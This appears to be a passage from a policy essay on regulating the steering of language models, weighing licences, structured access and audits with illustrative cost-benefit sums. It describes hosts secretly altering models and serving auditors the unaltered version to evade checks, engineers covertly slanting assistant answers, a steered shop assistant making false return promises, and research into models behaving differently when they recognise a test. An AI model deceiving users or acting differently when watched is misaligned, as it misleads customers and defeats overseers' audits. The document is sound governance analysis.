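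**The business.** A furniture shop steers its customer-service assistant to sound more reassuring, and the assistant begins to tell people that they can return anything, including made-to-order sofas. Suppose it does this in 5% of answers about returns. A test of 100 such questions would catch the fault at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The shop's supplier could run the test automatically and refuse to apply a vector that fails, so structured access also scores well. A personal licence would help if someone at the shop had to learn to run the test to get one, but the only person steering the model may be a manager adjusting a slider. Liability works better here than in the other cases because customers notice a broken promise and have a record of the conversation to prove it.

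**The academic.** A university researcher wants to know whether a closed model behaves worse when steering suppresses its signs of recognising a test. The obstacle is getting access. A personal licence would take time and money, and the developer could still refuse unless the law made developers accept the licence as proof of competence, much as the UK's accreditation scheme does for confidential data.

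Vetting researchers is not enough to keep a model safe. Hurel and colleagues report that Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023 and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. If the researchers had steered it through an interface, the weights would have stayed on Meta's servers. Hurel and colleagues also suggest contracts that protect good-faith researchers from legal claims but require them to report dangerous abilities to the developer within a set number of hours. Keeping a session log is reasonable, but tests before release and notices to users would be pointless because nobody else uses the researcher's copy.

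Customers of companies that host open models already can't be sure they are getting the published model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues, which found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that didn't statistically match those of the published weights. Cost-cutting, such as rounding the weights, is a more likely cause than steering, but customers can't see either.

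The host has the weights, so nobody can put it in a lower tier or behind an interface. A cloud provider's identity checks may reveal who the host is but not what it does to the model. A personal licence is easy to avoid, since an unlicensed engineer in another country can email the steering vector. The authority can more easily regulate a large host itself, and could require it to name the public file it started from, log its changes and let auditors compare the two.

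A dishonest host may try to recognise the auditor and serve it the original model while serving everyone else the altered one. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) proposes making the host commit to a fingerprint of the model's internal activity for each answer before the host learns what the auditor will ask to see. That makes cheating harder, though a small host abroad could ignore the scheme.

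### Which options work together?

A licence for the organisation and rules on the change each supply something the other lacks. The rules specify what a host must do, and the licence gives the authority a list of hosts, a right to inspect them and a penalty that hurts. Suppose an advertiser offers a host $50,000 to slant an assistant's answers, and the slant would do $200,000 of harm. If victims have a 10% chance of finding out and winning full damages, the host expects to pay

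0.10 × $200,000 = $20,000

and makes a profit. If logs and audits raise the chance to 40%, it expects to pay $80,000 and should turn the offer down. The threat of losing a licence worth $1 million a year to the host would add another $400,000 to the expected cost. But an authority may hesitate to close a host that thousands of businesses rely on, so it also needs smaller penalties, such as fines or a ban on steering for a few months.

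For outsiders who use a closed model, structured access works well with KYC. The interface limits what customers can do, and the identity check makes it harder for a banned customer to return. Access tiers let a university do more than a furniture shop. A personal licence adds less to this combination, because it would mostly check names and records the supplier already holds.

### A break-even sum

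Let N be the number of licensed operators, c the yearly cost of licensing each one, r the fraction by which the licence reduces harm, and H the harm that steering would otherwise be expected to do in a year. The licence is worth having if

r × H > N × c

or equivalently, if H > N × c ÷ r.

Suppose there are 20,000 operators and each costs $5,000 a year to license, which makes $100 million in all. If the licence prevents 10% of the harm, it pays only if expected harm exceeds

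$100 million ÷ 0.10 = $1 billion a year

or $50,000 per operator. All of these figures are illustrative. Nobody has counted the operators or put a value on the harm.

The assumption that a licence would prevent 10% of all harm is probably the weakest. Licensing midwives seems to have reduced deaths among their patients by about 18%, one of the best results in the literature. A steering licence that reduced harm from honest mistakes by 18%, but had no effect on fraud or secret abuse, would prevent 10% of all harm only if mistakes caused at least about 56% of it (10 ÷ 18).

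The cost estimate is also weak. While $5,000 might cover fees and a short course, Kleiner and Soltas found that licences delay entry to an occupation by about 1.1 years. An engineer who could earn $150,000 a year would lose $165,000 from that delay, or about $50,000 a year if the licence lasts for three years. The table shows how much yearly harm would justify the licence under different assumptions.

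| Cost per operator per year | Prevents 1% of harm | Prevents 10% | Prevents 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $2 billion | $200 million | $80 million |
| $5,000 | $10 billion | $1 billion | $400 million |
| $50,000 | $100 billion | $10 billion | $4 billion |

The thresholds range from $80 million to $100 billion, so the calculation can't settle whether to require a licence. It does show that a cheap licence with little effect can be harder to justify than a more expensive, effective one. People who worry about catastrophes may favour a licence because a 1% annual chance of a $100 billion disaster amounts to an expected harm of $1 billion a year.

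Other rules also change the result. If logs and tests had already prevented 30% of the harm, a licence that prevented 10% of the remainder would be worth its cost only if the original harm exceeded $100 million ÷ (0.10 × 0.70), or about $1.4 billion.

### The best case for a personal licence

The sum treats all 20,000 operators alike, but an engineer who can steer a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could do far more damage than the manager of a furniture shop. Suppose 500 people can steer the most widely used models and account for 80% of the potential harm. Licensing only them at $5,000 each costs $2.5 million. If the licence prevents 10% of the harm they would do, it pays once total harm exceeds

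$2.5 million ÷ (0.80 × 0.10) ≈ $31 million a year

which is a much lower bar than $1 billion.

A licence would also stay with engineers when they change jobs. At present, an engineer dismissed by one laboratory for secretly steering a model can join another that may never learn why. Rules governing changes to a model are weakest when the whole management wants the model slanted. That is when an engineer most needs a reason to refuse, and the professional duty in Sharma's proposal would provide one, unlike software that checks for approval. An experienced engineer may also recognise a danger that the required tests don't cover.

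But the people in this small group are the most likely to pass any exam. If the licence prevented only 1% of the harm they do, the threshold would rise to about $310 million. Their employers would also have much influence over the exam.

Narrower measures could also bring the same benefits. A public register of people whom a tribunal has barred from steering would let employers check an engineer's record without making everyone else sit an exam. Legal protection for employees who refuse or report an order to steer secretly would help them stand up to management, and it would also cover the colleague who approves the change. Neither measure would prove that an engineer is competent. To test competence, an authority could give the 500 a practical exam on a model with a planted fault, then check whether those who pass make fewer mistakes before extending the requirement to anyone else.
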